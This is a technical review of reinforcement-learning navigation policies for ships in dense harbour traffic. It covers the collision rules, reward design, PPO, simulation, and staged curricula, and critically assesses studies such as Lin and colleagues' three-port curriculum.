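# The safety of vessel navigation learned by reinforcement learning in dense harbour traffic

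## Harbour traffic, the collision rules and how a navigation policy is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to raise later scores. For a ship, the training produces a policy, a function that turns what the vessel observes into a command for rudder, heading or speed. Much of the early work dealt with fixed obstacles, or with one or two other vessels in open water. Researchers now train policies in simulated ports full of moving traffic, and some have run the trained policy on a real boat. It is not yet known whether such a policy can be safe with other people's ships a few hundred metres away.

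The usual argument for learned navigation starts from human error. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) cites European Maritime Safety Agency figures that attribute over 53% of maritime accidents between 2014 and 2020 to human actions. This percentage does not account for the collisions that crews prevented, so it cannot serve as a safety benchmark for a navigation program.

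### What a harbour adds to open water

At sea, a ship usually has miles in which to turn away from another. *Simulation and Application of Model-Based and Model-Free Track Controllers for Ship Manoeuvring* (Eloot, Cisneros and colleagues, 2025) describes tighter conditions in ports and inland waterways, where ships have little water under the keel and banks close on either side, and the bottom, the banks and passing ships all exert forces on the hull. On the Western Scheldt, the estuary that leads to Antwerp, waves from sea-going ships can hinder inland barges in the main fairway, the marked lane that ships follow. Barges can avoid the waves by using side channels, but they then cross the main fairway more often, which raises the risk of collision. On one narrow Belgian canal, recorded tracks show that vessels in both directions keep near the centre line and form two lanes only to meet or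 overtake. Two vessels approaching bow to bow is routine on that canal, but at sea it calls for prompt action.

Vessels in a port also move in very different ways. Ferries cross the fairway on a timetable, while anchored ships swing with wind and tide and hide whatever is behind them. Under the collision rules in NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, a tug whose tow severely limits her turning is "restricted in her ability to maneuver", and an ordinary power-driven vessel must keep out of her way. A policy therefore needs information about what the other vessel is doing as well as where she is.

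Much of that knowledge comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. Passenger ships, cargo ships above 500 tonnes, and all vessels above 300 tonnes on international voyages must carry it, according to Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*. Yachts, small workboats and kayaks are mostly exempt. Radar can fill some of the gap, but it may not detect small vessels at an adequate range, a limitation stated in the collision rules. Larsen and colleagues sensibly conclude that an autonomous vessel should use AIS without depending on it.

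A pilot, a mariner with local knowledge, boards a large ship to guide it into harbour. A vessel traffic service, a shore station with radar and radio, tracks the ships in its area and advises or directs them. Two masters may also agree by radio how their ships will pass. A policy whose inputs are positions and speeds has no access to that conversation, so it cannot distinguish a ship that holds its course by agreement from one whose crew has not noticed any other vessel.

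Large ships also respond slowly. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* (2026), a preprint without peer review, points out that inertia and delayed steering can make a path that is clear on the chart impossible to sail. Waltz and Okhrin, for example, simulate a tanker 320 m long. They divide its rate of turn by 0.004 radians a second to bring it roughly between −1 and 1, which implies a maximum of about a quarter of a degree a second. At that rate, a 45-degree turn takes more than three minutes.

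### The collision rules

The COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, date from a 1972 convention and took effect on 15 July 1977. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, counts 41 rules in its overview, *COLREG*. The rules apply on the high seas and on all connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate, which includes most ports. Rule 1 also allows local authorities to make special rules for their harbours and rivers, but these should conform to the COLREGs as closely as possible.

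Rules 13 to 17 govern encounters between vessels in sight of one another. In most encounters, one is the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other is the stand-on vessel, which must at first hold its course and speed. The table lists these duties alongside the angles that Waltz and Okhrin use to recognise each type of encounter. "Own ship" is the vessel the policy controls, and "target" is the vessel it meets.

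| Encounter | Duty | Angles in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | The overtaking vessel keeps clear until she is past | Own ship at least 112.5° off the target's bow, headings within 67.5° of each other, own ship faster |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port to port | Target within 5° of own ship's bow, headings within 5° of opposite |
| Crossing, target to starboard (Rules 15 and 16) | Own ship gives way, early and substantially, and avoids crossing ahead | Target 5° to 112.5° off the bow, clockwise; target's heading 185° to 292.5° clockwise from own |
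| Crossing, target to port (Rules 15 and 17) | Own ship stands on | Target 247.5° to 355° off the bow, clockwise; target's heading 67.5° to 175° clockwise from own |

Only some of these numbers come from the rules. Rule 13 defines overtaking as approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam, which is 112.5 degrees from the bow. Rule 14 covers a vessel "ahead or nearly ahead", and the 5 degrees is a programmer's interpretation of that phrase. Rule 14 also requires a mariner in doubt to assume that the situation is head-on. A program with a sharp boundary at 5 degrees makes no allowance for doubt, and near that boundary a small error in a measured bearing can change the duty it applies.

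The stand-on vessel's duty is the hardest to program because it changes as the encounter develops. Under Rule 17, the vessel must at first hold its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action, and it must do so when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. If it acts early in a crossing, it should if possible avoid turning to port for a vessel on its own port side. Waltz and Okhrin leave most of this out. Their target ships sail straight on whatever happens, so in practice the ship their policy controls has to avoid them.

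Other rules govern conduct before and during an encounter. Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. Rule 6 requires a safe speed, judged by visibility, traffic density, stopping distance, turning ability, wind, current and depth. Rule 8 calls for action taken in ample time and large enough for the other vessel to notice, and it discourages a series of small alterations; a vessel that needs more time must slow down, stop or reverse. Rule 2 holds crews to the ordinary practice of seamen and allows them to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so obeying the other rules is not always a complete defence.

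Rule 9 matters most in a harbour approach. It requires a vessel in a narrow channel to keep to the channel's starboard side. Vessels under 20 m and sailing vessels must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only inside the channel, and no vessel may cross the channel if doing so impedes such a ship. If a vessel can overtake only when the slower one makes room, it asks by whistle signal, and the slower vessel signals back if it agrees. Rule 10 covers traffic separation schemes, which are charted lanes for opposing streams of ships. A vessel that has to cross the lanes does so as close to right angles as practicable. IMO has adopted nearly 200 of these schemes. It cites a 1981 study of the Dover Strait, where there were 60 collisions from 1956 to 1960 and 16 twenty years later, after lanes were introduced. Other changes over those twenty years may also have contributed to the fall, although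 IMO adds that collisions rose sharply in areas without schemes.

Turning this text into code means choosing numbers for phrases that don't specify any. Larsen and colleagues point to "large enough" in Rule 8 and "substantial action" in Rule 16. They found Rules 6 and 8 particularly hard to quantify and confined their own work to Rules 14 to 16. That is understandable for an experiment, but it leaves out safe speed (Rule 6), which a careful pilot would probably consider first in a harbour.

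### A crossing in numbers

Navigators measure the danger of an encounter by asking how close two vessels will come if neither changes course or speed. The distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is the smallest separation they will reach, and the time to that point (TCPA) is how long they have. Write $\mathbf{p}$ for the target's position minus own ship's position, and $\mathbf{w}$ for the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity. Then

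$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|^2}, \qquad \text{DCPA} = |\mathbf{p} + \text{TCPA}\cdot\mathbf{w}|.$$

Suppose own ship heads north at 10 knots, or 5.14 m/s. A target 1,000 m ahead and 600 m to starboard heads west at 6 knots, or 3.09 m/s. With east first and north second, $\mathbf{p}$ is (600, 1,000) m and $\mathbf{w}$ is (−3.09, −5.14) m/s. The product $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{w}$ is about −7,000 and $|\mathbf{w}|^2$ is about 36, so TCPA is about 194 seconds. In that time own ship travels 1,000 m north and the target 600 m west, so they reach the same point and DCPA is zero.

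The target bears 31 degrees off own ship's starboard bow, so this is a crossing under Rule 15 and own ship must give way. Instantly halving her speed would raise DCPA to about 384 m, while an instant 45-degree turn to starboard would raise it to about 594 m and take her behind the target. Real ships take time to slow down or turn. Waltz and Okhrin's tanker, which turns at a quarter of a degree per second, would still be turning when the 194 seconds ran out.

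The duties change if the same two ships meet in a harbour. If own ship can navigate safely only in the channel because of her draught, Rule 9 forbids the target to cross in her way. Rule 8 still keeps own ship fully bound by the steering rules once a risk of collision exists, so both vessels have a duty to act. On the Great Lakes, the Mississippi system and certain other American waters, a local rule requires a power-driven vessel crossing a river to keep out of the way of one going up or down it. If own ship is following such a river, the target must therefore give way. Because the positions and speeds are unchanged, a policy that learned only Rule 15 would still assign that duty to own ship.

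DCPA and TCPA have three weaknesses. They assume that ships hold a straight course. They also treat each ship as a point, which is inaccurate for a tug with 200 m of towline behind it, and under Rule 7 risk can exist near a tow or a very large vessel even when its bearing is clearly changing. Waltz and Okhrin describe a third weakness, which affects two ships close together on almost the same course. Their closest approach can be far in the future or long past, which suggests little danger, but a slight turn by either ship makes TCPA dangerously short.

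For that reason researchers often add a ship domain, the area around a vessel that her navigator wants to keep free of others. Domains tend to extend further to starboard, where Rule 15 creates a duty to give way. Designers must also choose what counts as a violation. Larsen and colleagues list four versions: no target may enter own ship's domain, own ship may not enter a target's, neither may enter the other's, or the two domains may not overlap at all. Waltz and Okhrin's domain extends three ship lengths (960 m) in two of its four directions and one length in the others. Few harbour channels could fit this domain, so a policy for a port needs a smaller one. The designer decides how much smaller before training begins, by judging how much risk is acceptable.

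### The crossing as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning divides the crossing into steps. At each step the policy receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward. In Waltz and Okhrin's set-up a step lasts 3 seconds, so the policy makes about 65 decisions between the start of the worked case and the collision.

The observation contains own ship's speeds, rate of turn and rudder angle, and the distance and direction to its goal. For each target ship, it also includes the relative heading, speed, distance, bearing, type of encounter, and a collision-risk score between 0 and 1. The score combines DCPA, TCPA, current distance and the ship domain. With the constants Waltz and Okhrin chose for their tanker, the worked case scores about 0.83.

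Each action turns the rudder 5 degrees to either side or leaves it unchanged, within a limit of 20 degrees. Engine power stays fixed. That is defensible for a tanker on the ocean, where crews generally prefer steering to changing speed, but it removes the option of slowing or stopping, which Rule 8 prescribes when time is short. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (Lin, Zhang and Yuen, 2026) uses a policy that controls both speed and rate of turn, while *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses one that chooses among eighteen headings. None of these policies can sound a whistle, so none can signal for permission to overtake under Rule 9.

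The designer uses the reward to set how much each kind of behaviour counts. Waltz and Okhrin's reward is a weighted sum. In the worked case, own ship receives a penalty of about 0.27 a step for collision risk and another 0.33 for turning to port, the wrong way for this encounter. Pointing 45 degrees away from the goal adds a penalty of 0.08, and each step with a target inside the ship domain adds 2.9. One such step is therefore penalised as much as 36 steps, or 108 seconds, of sailing 45 degrees off course. The researchers found the weights by trying many combinations. The reward penalises a collision but does not forbid it, so a policy will accept the penalty wherever the alternatives score worse, unless a separate safety filter overrules the command.

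An episode is one run, which here ends when own ship reaches the goal or after 1,500 steps. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards in the episode, with later rewards counting slightly less. Waltz and Okhrin discount rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a penalty 65 steps away still counts at about 94% of its value. A policy can therefore learn to turn early, which lowers the score now but avoids a larger penalty three minutes later.

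The algorithm can only learn what an action leads to by trying it, so it must explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best. Waltz and Okhrin's training begins with entirely random rudder commands, reduces the random share to one in ten over the first million steps, and then holds it there. Much of the early experience is bad seamanship, but without examples of near misses and collisions the algorithm would have no basis for scoring them.

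The policy acts under partial observability, meaning that its observation leaves out part of the true situation. Lin and colleagues divide the radar picture into sectors and give the policy the nearest object in each, so a small boat behind an anchored ship in the same sector is missing from the radar input. To compensate, they use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, while Cui and colleagues feed a sequence of past observations into the network. Memory can help only if the boat was observed before it disappeared behind the ship. To handle a boat that was hidden all along, the policy would have to learn the caution that Rule 9 requires near bends and obstructions.

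### Proximal policy optimisation

The algorithm behind most of these policies is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017. Both *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describe its wide use in ship studies. (Waltz and Okhrin used an older family, deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of every possible action and pick the highest.)

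A PPO policy gives each available action a probability and draws from them, so exploration is built in. The algorithm runs the current policy through a batch of simulated encounters. For each action it estimates an advantage, the amount by which the outcome beat what a second network, the critic, expected from that situation. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The danger is overreaction to one lucky batch, and PPO limits it by maximising

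$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. Suppose the policy turned to starboard in the worked case with probability 0.30, the turn had a positive advantage, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Raising that probability increases the objective only up to 0.36. The next batch, collected with the updated policy, can change the probability again.

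The clip makes training steadier but does not limit what the ship does, so a policy can converge smoothly on a dangerous habit if that habit earns reward. The review similarly notes that, with PPO, safety and compliance still depend on the information and constraints around the policy. It also finds no basis for ranking PPO above its main alternatives, because the studies differ in ships, rewards and traffic all at once.

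### Why the training happens in simulators

Navigation policies are trained in simulators partly because training requires so much sailing. Waltz and Okhrin trained for 10 million steps of 3 seconds each, which would take a real ship 347 days of nonstop sailing. A simulator shortens that time, and Cui and colleagues built one that runs many encounters in parallel on graphics processors. Training also uses data from many collisions, which no port could supply. Waltz and Okhrin let training episodes continue after a collision so that the algorithm would collect more examples of severe penalties.

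A policy trained in simulation, however, learns only from the conditions the simulator includes. Waltz and Okhrin assume no wind, waves or current. According to *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, the other ships in such studies either do not react or follow learned policies; its own training adds a vessel that reacts according to the collision rules. Realistic ship motion is also hard to simulate in ports. Flanders Hydraulics, a Belgian research institute, derives its models of ships in confined water from hundreds to thousands of towing-tank tests, and Eloot and colleagues note that most vessels worldwide have no such model. Lin and colleagues' simulated ports use a simplified motion model that omits rudder and propeller dynamics, so ships can handle unrealistically even when the simulated coastline is accurate.

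"Refining a policy in dense traffic" can mean training it in simulated traffic or continuing to train it on a vessel in real traffic. In the studies by Lin and by Cui and their colleagues, all learning takes place in simulation. Lin and colleagues begin with a single vessel and add traffic in stages until the simulated water is crowded. The policy's parameters then stay fixed, and in their design each vessel runs a copy on board. Cui and colleagues put their policy on a 17-ton unmanned vessel without further training. A recurrent policy's memory still changes during a voyage as observations arrive, but the function that maps observations and memory to commands does not.

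If a policy kept learning on a working vessel, real encounters would keep changing its parameters. If it also explored as Waltz and Okhrin's policy did late in training, choosing at random one time in ten, it would give a random rudder command about every 30 seconds, or six or seven times before the closest point in the worked crossing. A developer could switch exploration off, but the policy would then learn only from what it already does and find out little about alternatives. Even then, testing would remain a problem. An assessor can put a fixed policy through thousands of encounters and know that the same function will be on the bridge, but each update in service would produce a function that the assessor has not examined.

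## Training in stages from quiet water to crowded ports

A policy that starts from random commands in a crowded port learns slowly because it usually hits a quay or another vessel, or runs out of time, which leaves the algorithm few successes to learn from. *OGR-MARL* (Mao, Wang and Peng, 2026) describes learners in a simulated port waterway that use up their training on collisions or never leave the harbour. A curriculum is meant to avoid this by starting with scenarios that an unskilled policy can sometimes complete and moving to harder ones later.

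A policy that handles simple encounters correctly may still fail in traffic. The policy that Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues trained behaved correctly in all 100 test episodes of each of three encounter types (head-on, and crossing from either side), but they warn that nothing guarantees the same behaviour in more complex scenarios. A curriculum is meant to carry such skills over to a port. It may shorten training, which mainly helps the developer, or make the final policy safer, which matters to everyone else on the water. A steeper learning curve is evidence only of shorter training, not of a safer policy.

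### What makes a scenario harder

Designers can vary several features of the training stages. Lin and colleagues change the number of vessels the policy controls, the behaviour of the other traffic, and the surroundings, which range from open water with a few buoys to narrow channels with wind and waves. Iskandar and Kovács (2023), in *Curriculum Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Robotic Navigation Task*, grade the stages for a swarm of five small robots by swarm size, the difficulty of avoiding collisions and the distance to the targets.

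Mao and colleagues keep the traffic the same through all five training stages and make the chase more demanding. In each stage, four controlled boats chase a fleeing one while four cargo ships run along the centres of their lanes at constant speed. Over the five stages, the fleeing boat's speed rises from 4.75 to 5.10 simulation units a second, the capture distance shrinks from 8 units to 5, and the penalty for breaking the port's rules grows from 15% of its full weight to 100%. Starting with a low penalty is questionable for safety, because the policy forms its first habits in a port where cutting across an anchorage is penalised only lightly, and the later stages then have to undo them.

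Counting vessels is a crude way to measure difficulty, since ten anchored ships may trouble a navigator less than two converging ones. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, count only the obstacles that threaten the vessel at the same time, and add a collision-risk score. To calculate it, a program takes 11 levels of thrust and 11 of turning force, which makes 121 possible commands. It projects the vessel's path under each one, assuming that the obstacles keep their course and speed, and counts the paths that end in a collision:

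$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{commands that lead to a collision}}{\text{commands tried}}.$$

If 90 of the 121 commands end badly, the score is 0.74. Unlike DCPA, the score depends on how well own ship can manoeuvre, so the same traffic gives a tanker a higher score than a tug. Hart and Okhrin are unhappy with the assumption that the vessel holds a single command for the whole projection, because a real navigator would change it. They also model obstacles as moving discs, so a harbour version would have to count the commands that end on a bank or a quay. In a narrow channel, those may be most of the commands.

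Hart and Okhrin trained policies at different levels of difficulty and found that shifting the training towards harder cases greatly improved final obstacle avoidance for a general test vehicle, a mobile robot and a ship. Their comparison policy, which trained with randomly scattered obstacles, did much worse. Random scattering produces few dangerous situations to learn from. Waltz and Okhrin address the same problem by placing each target ship so that own ship has to steer to avoid it. Their training has no stages. Each episode contains no target ship with probability 0.1, or one, two or three with probability 0.3 each. A curriculum therefore has to outperform a carefully built random mixture to show its value, but ship researchers often compare it with something much weaker.

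### Fixed schedules, promotion tests and automatic selection

The simplest schedule starts each stage after a fixed number of training steps. In Mao and colleagues' study, new stages begin after 16,000, 56,000, 288,000 and 400,000 of 700,000 steps. Such a schedule is easy to repeat, but it moves on whether or not the policy has learned anything. Reward fell around step 300,000, which Mao and colleagues link to the harder settings, and then recovered. The trained boats captured their target in 75% of 100 test episodes. On a map of Xiazhimen, a real waterway in eastern China, with traffic derived from AIS data, the rate was 66.7% (95% interval 41.7% to 84.8%). The researchers removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed, but they did not remove the curriculum, so its contribution to the 75% is unknown.

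Under promotion by performance, a policy moves to the next stage only after it passes a test. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Su and Aouf (2026) require the success rate of their simulated drones to exceed a threshold and the collision rate to stay under a ceiling. They include the ceiling because a policy tested only on success can advance by taking risks that usually succeed, and this reason applies equally to ships.

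In an automatic curriculum, a program chooses training scenarios based on what the policy can currently do. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the standard form as a game between a teacher, which generates scenarios, and a student, which tries to solve them. If the teacher scores every scenario equally, it generates them at random, which is called domain randomisation. Many teachers instead choose scenarios with high regret, the gap between the policy's return on a scenario and the best possible return. The best possible return is unknown in complicated scenarios, so the programs estimate it.

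Those estimates can be poor. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates on simulated wheeled robots that navigate by laser range-finder. Neither reliably identified the scenarios a robot could solve only some of the time, so the robots spent much of their training on layouts they had already mastered. When several robots shared the space, the case closest to a harbour, the established automatic curricula did no better than training on random scenarios.

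Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with a simpler score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a scenario. With their usual settings, the program tries the current policy on 5,000 random layouts and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of the training scenarios come from that set and half are random, and the program refreshes the set after every 50 rounds of training. This method beat the established curricula and random scenarios. To test for weaknesses, they ran each single-robot policy ten times on each of 10,000 solvable layouts, then ran it again on the layouts where it did worst. Average success over all layouts was similar for every method, and the difference appeared in the worst cases. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) has since proposed a better estimate of regret, so automatic curricula based on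 regret may still work despite the failure of the older estimates.

The $p(1-p)$ score gives too little weight to rare collisions. A scenario that the policy solves half the time scores 0.25, while one that it solves 99 times in 100 scores 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. The selector therefore gives low priority to an encounter that ends in a collision one time in a hundred, although no port would tolerate that rate. Training on failures generated by a search program emphasizes these cases instead.

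Training can also randomise the port layout. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) presents a simulator that generates port layouts procedurally. Its developers trained a policy in the simulator for 5,000 episodes in a single run, then tested it for ten episodes on each of 25 unseen layouts. A curriculum built on three fixed ports includes no comparable test on unseen layouts.

### Los Angeles, Singapore and Rotterdam

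Lin and colleagues published the most complete harbour curriculum in August 2026. It has three stages, each in a simplified copy of a real port. All the controlled vessels share one recurrent policy, trained with PPO. The reward combines progress, heading, distance from other vessels and compliance with the collision rules. A training run of 5 million steps in eight parallel simulations takes six to eight hours on a single workstation.

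| | Stage 1: Los Angeles | Stage 2: Singapore | Stage 3: Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled and scripted vessels | 1 and 0, then 1 and 1 | 2 and 2, then 2 and 4 | 4 or more of each |
| Encounters | None, then one of a fixed type | Random type | Random mixture |
| Obstacles | Sparse | Moderate, then dense | Dense |
| Weather | Calm | Calm, then waves | Wind and waves |
| Success | 96.2% | 90.5% | 85.6% |
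| Collisions | 2.1% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

In Los Angeles, 1.7% of voyages ended in neither success nor collision, compared with 5.5% in Singapore and 8.1% in Rotterdam. Most of these presumably ran out of time. The policy's success rate fell by 10.6 percentage points between Los Angeles and Rotterdam, and collisions account for 4.2 of those points. The rest of the drop seems to come from hesitation, which is a less serious failure than a collision, though a slow vessel in a fairway obstructs the traffic behind it.

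A collision rate of 6.3%, or about one voyage in 16, would be far too high for a working harbour. Lin and colleagues call this result robust, and it is compared with their other policies. The average minimum passing distance is 2.2 m in Los Angeles and 3.5 m in Rotterdam, which is tight even for the inspection and support craft they have in mind.

A policy moves to the next stage when it succeeds in 80% of 100 episodes. Lin and colleagues also allow promotion after a fixed number of episodes, so a policy could in principle reach Rotterdam without ever meeting that threshold. They mention collision frequency and rule compliance as further criteria but give no thresholds. A policy that arrived 80 times and collided 20 times would be promoted if only the 80% threshold applied.

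A test of 100 episodes is also noisy. Suppose that a policy's true success rate is 75% and that the episodes are independent. The chance of at least 80 successes is then

$$P(X \ge 80) = \sum_{k=80}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.75^{k}\, 0.25^{100-k} \approx 0.15.$$

The policy passes about one test in seven. If it took five separate tests without improving, it would have a 55% chance of passing at least one. Lin and colleagues in one place describe the test as a moving window over recent episodes, which gives a mediocre policy many more chances to pass, although overlapping windows are far from independent. The test does keep out weak policies, since one with a true rate of 70% passes a single test less than 2% of the time. A false pass does little harm during training, because the policy goes on learning, but it would do harm if somebody later took the promotion record as evidence that the policy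 had mastered the earlier port.

For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained three other policies with the same observations, actions and reward. Two use the off-policy algorithms soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which reuse stored experience from earlier in training.

| Policy | Memory | Curriculum | Success | Collisions | Minimum passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
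| Lin and colleagues' PPO | Yes | Yes | 85.6% | 6.3% | 3.5 m |
| SAC | No | No | 78.2% | 18.1% | 2.5 m |
| Standard PPO | No | No | 70.2% | 16.8% | 2.4 m |
| DDPG | No | No | 55.7% | 34.5% | 1.9 m |

The gap in collisions is large, but the table doesn't isolate the curriculum's effect, because only the winning policy also has memory. In Los Angeles, SAC came close to the winner, with 94.1% success and 2.3% collisions, but it fell behind as traffic became denser. Memory could explain that pattern as easily as staged training, because ships block one another from view more often in dense traffic.

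Better evidence comes from the ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time. A policy trained only in Rotterdam lost more than 20% of the full method's success, collided much more often and followed the rules less consistently. This is the study's strongest result for the curriculum. A variant without a curriculum lost roughly 10 to 15%, as did one that gave each vessel its own policy instead of a shared one, so pooling the vessels' experience contributed about as much to success as putting the stages in order. The separate policies also raised collisions by about 40%.

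Even the Rotterdam-only result has another possible explanation. That policy trained in one port, while the full curriculum used three, so variety may have helped more than order did. Training a policy on all three ports in random order, for the same number of steps, would separate the two effects. The variant without a curriculum may be that control, but the description of the experiment is inconsistent. According to it, the first six of the nine configurations went through the full curriculum, yet the variant without a curriculum must be one of those six.

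A difference in tasks may explain why the Rotterdam-only result also appears to conflict with Hart and Okhrin's finding that harder training helped. Their vehicle has no destination and only has to avoid obstacles during short episodes, so it gets useful feedback from the start. A vessel that must also find its way through Rotterdam may never reach the goal early in training, in which case it learns nothing from the reward for arriving. If this explanation is right, a curriculum mainly helps the policy learn to complete the voyage, and a developer could make the encounters dangerous as soon as the policy can do that.

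Lin and colleagues also tested the trained policy in Rotterdam with 12 controlled and 12 scripted vessels. They report early avoidance, steady separation where several vessels cross, and less steering oscillation. Success across the Rotterdam tests fell from 83.5% to 80.1%, presumably from the lightest traffic to the heaviest. Neither number matches the 85.6% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the weather stayed the same across these tests, they are the study's closest measure of the effect of density alone, with success falling only 3.4 percentage points as traffic tripled.

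The result is encouraging, but half of the 24 vessels ran the same policy. Copies that train together can develop habits that suit each other, and a real harbour contains no copies. The other twelve vessels followed scripts that obey the collision rules, as scripted vessels do in every stage, so the policy never encountered a ferry that failed to give way or a yacht that turned the wrong way in a head-on meeting. The reported rates therefore apply to crowded water with well-behaved traffic, and vessels in real harbours often behave worse.

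The decline from 96.2% to 85.6% also cannot be attributed to density alone, because the coastline, number of vessels, obstacles and weather all change between Los Angeles and Rotterdam. Even within the Singapore stage, where success dropped from about 90% with two scripted vessels to 87.3% with four, the obstacles became denser and waves appeared at the same time. To separate these effects, the researchers could test the trained policy in one port and vary only the number of vessels, then fix that number and vary the wind. Testing takes far less computing than training, so limited computing is a weak reason to omit these tests.

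### A curriculum built on ocean traffic

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation*, built their simulator from AIS records of ship traffic in part of the Indian Ocean, whereas Lin and colleagues did not use recorded traffic. A diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images, adds artificial ship tracks that resemble the recorded ones. The simulation includes currents that vary by month and hundreds of vessels. A second model, trained on two years of operating records from several hundred ships, predicts fuel use.

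The curriculum changes only how close the ship must come to its destination to count as having arrived. The arrival radius starts at 5 nautical miles and shrinks steadily from episode to episode, and the ship earns a bonus of 30 points for reaching it. This makes success less rare early in training, since a ship reaches a circle 10 nautical miles across sooner than a point. The curriculum does not make the traffic heavier, so it does not train the policy step by step to handle other ships.

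Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without the shrinking radius on three voyages. A higher risk score means more dangerous sailing.

| Voyage | Reward, without and with | Fuel, without and with | Risk score, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (21 hours) | 139.6 and 154.0 | 21.9 and 18.0 | 1.07 and 0.89 |
| 2 (46 hours) | −708.8 and 294.1 | 49.0 and 20.0 | 3.27 and 4.75 |
| 3 (21 hours) | 150.0 and 145.0 | 19.6 and 28.6 | 5.90 and 2.14 |

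The vessel completed the long voyage only when trained with the curriculum. Results on the third voyage were mixed, as the curriculum cut the risk score by 64% but raised fuel use by 46% and slightly lowered the reward. Zhang and colleagues write that it did better on every measure except for a slight disadvantage in fuel, but their own numbers contradict this. Training is meant to maximise reward, so by that measure the curriculum did not help on this voyage, although most mariners would surely prefer the safer passage. With three voyages and a single figure for each, luck in training could account for some of these differences. The shrinking radius also does not guarantee success, since another algorithm trained with it, an advantage actor-critic, ended two of the three voyages with a negative reward.

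The study leaves out most of what makes a harbour hard to navigate. It models no channels, banks or berths, and its reward has no term for the COLREGs, only a penalty based on DCPA and TCPA. That penalty treats half a nautical mile (926 m) as the smallest safe distance, but in many ports the whole fairway is narrower. The policy observes the traffic as a grid of 64 by 64 cells. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the grid covers ten nautical miles on each side, so each cell is about 289 m wide and two vessels passing in a channel could share one. The first arrival radius is so large that a ship may count as arrived before it has picked up its pilot. The study is therefore evidence about open-sea voyages, and it supports harbour training only by showing that an easier target early on can help a policy learn to finish.

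### Whether later stages erase earlier skills

Training in stages risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones, which training on a random mixture of scenarios mostly avoids. Each new stage adjusts the same parameters that produced the earlier skills, and nothing in the new scenarios rewards preserving those skills. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which concerns mathematical reasoning rather than vehicles, attributes the forgetting to easy and hard tasks having different best settings, so training on hard tasks moves the model away from what worked on easy ones. The model also tends to apply its hard-task strategies to easy tasks, where they may fit badly. Similarly, a ship policy that has just trained in crowded water might make large early turns in a quiet crossing where its duty is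 to stand on.

Reinforcement learning programs trained in stages have sometimes lost earlier skills or performed worse, though these examples come from puzzles and games rather than ships. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a program worked through puzzles with more and more boxes, and its success on puzzles with few boxes gradually fell. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) reports that training first on small versions of a game and then on larger ones improved play at low difficulty, but at high difficulty the two phases interfered so badly that performance dropped. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), a program learning to collect items in Minecraft repeatedly lost whole groups of skills and had to rediscover them.

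It is uncertain how far this carries over to harbours. The three ports in Lin and colleagues' curriculum share a vessel, a set of sensors and a rule book, so they are more alike than the surface and the underground of Minecraft, and forgetting may well be milder. But *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relation between forgetting and task similarity as an open problem, not yet quantified for reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have to measure forgetting, because there is no accepted way to predict it.

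The Minecraft study found two defences against forgetting. The simpler one is to sample all tasks at random throughout training, but this gives up the curriculum. The other is to keep checking old tasks and bring them back when performance on them changes in either direction. Su and Aouf build a similar check into promotion to the next stage. After each stage, their program retests the drones on every scenario they have already mastered and adds fresh experience from those scenarios to the store the algorithm learns from. PPO keeps no such store, so a team using it would have to mix some quiet-water episodes into every later batch.

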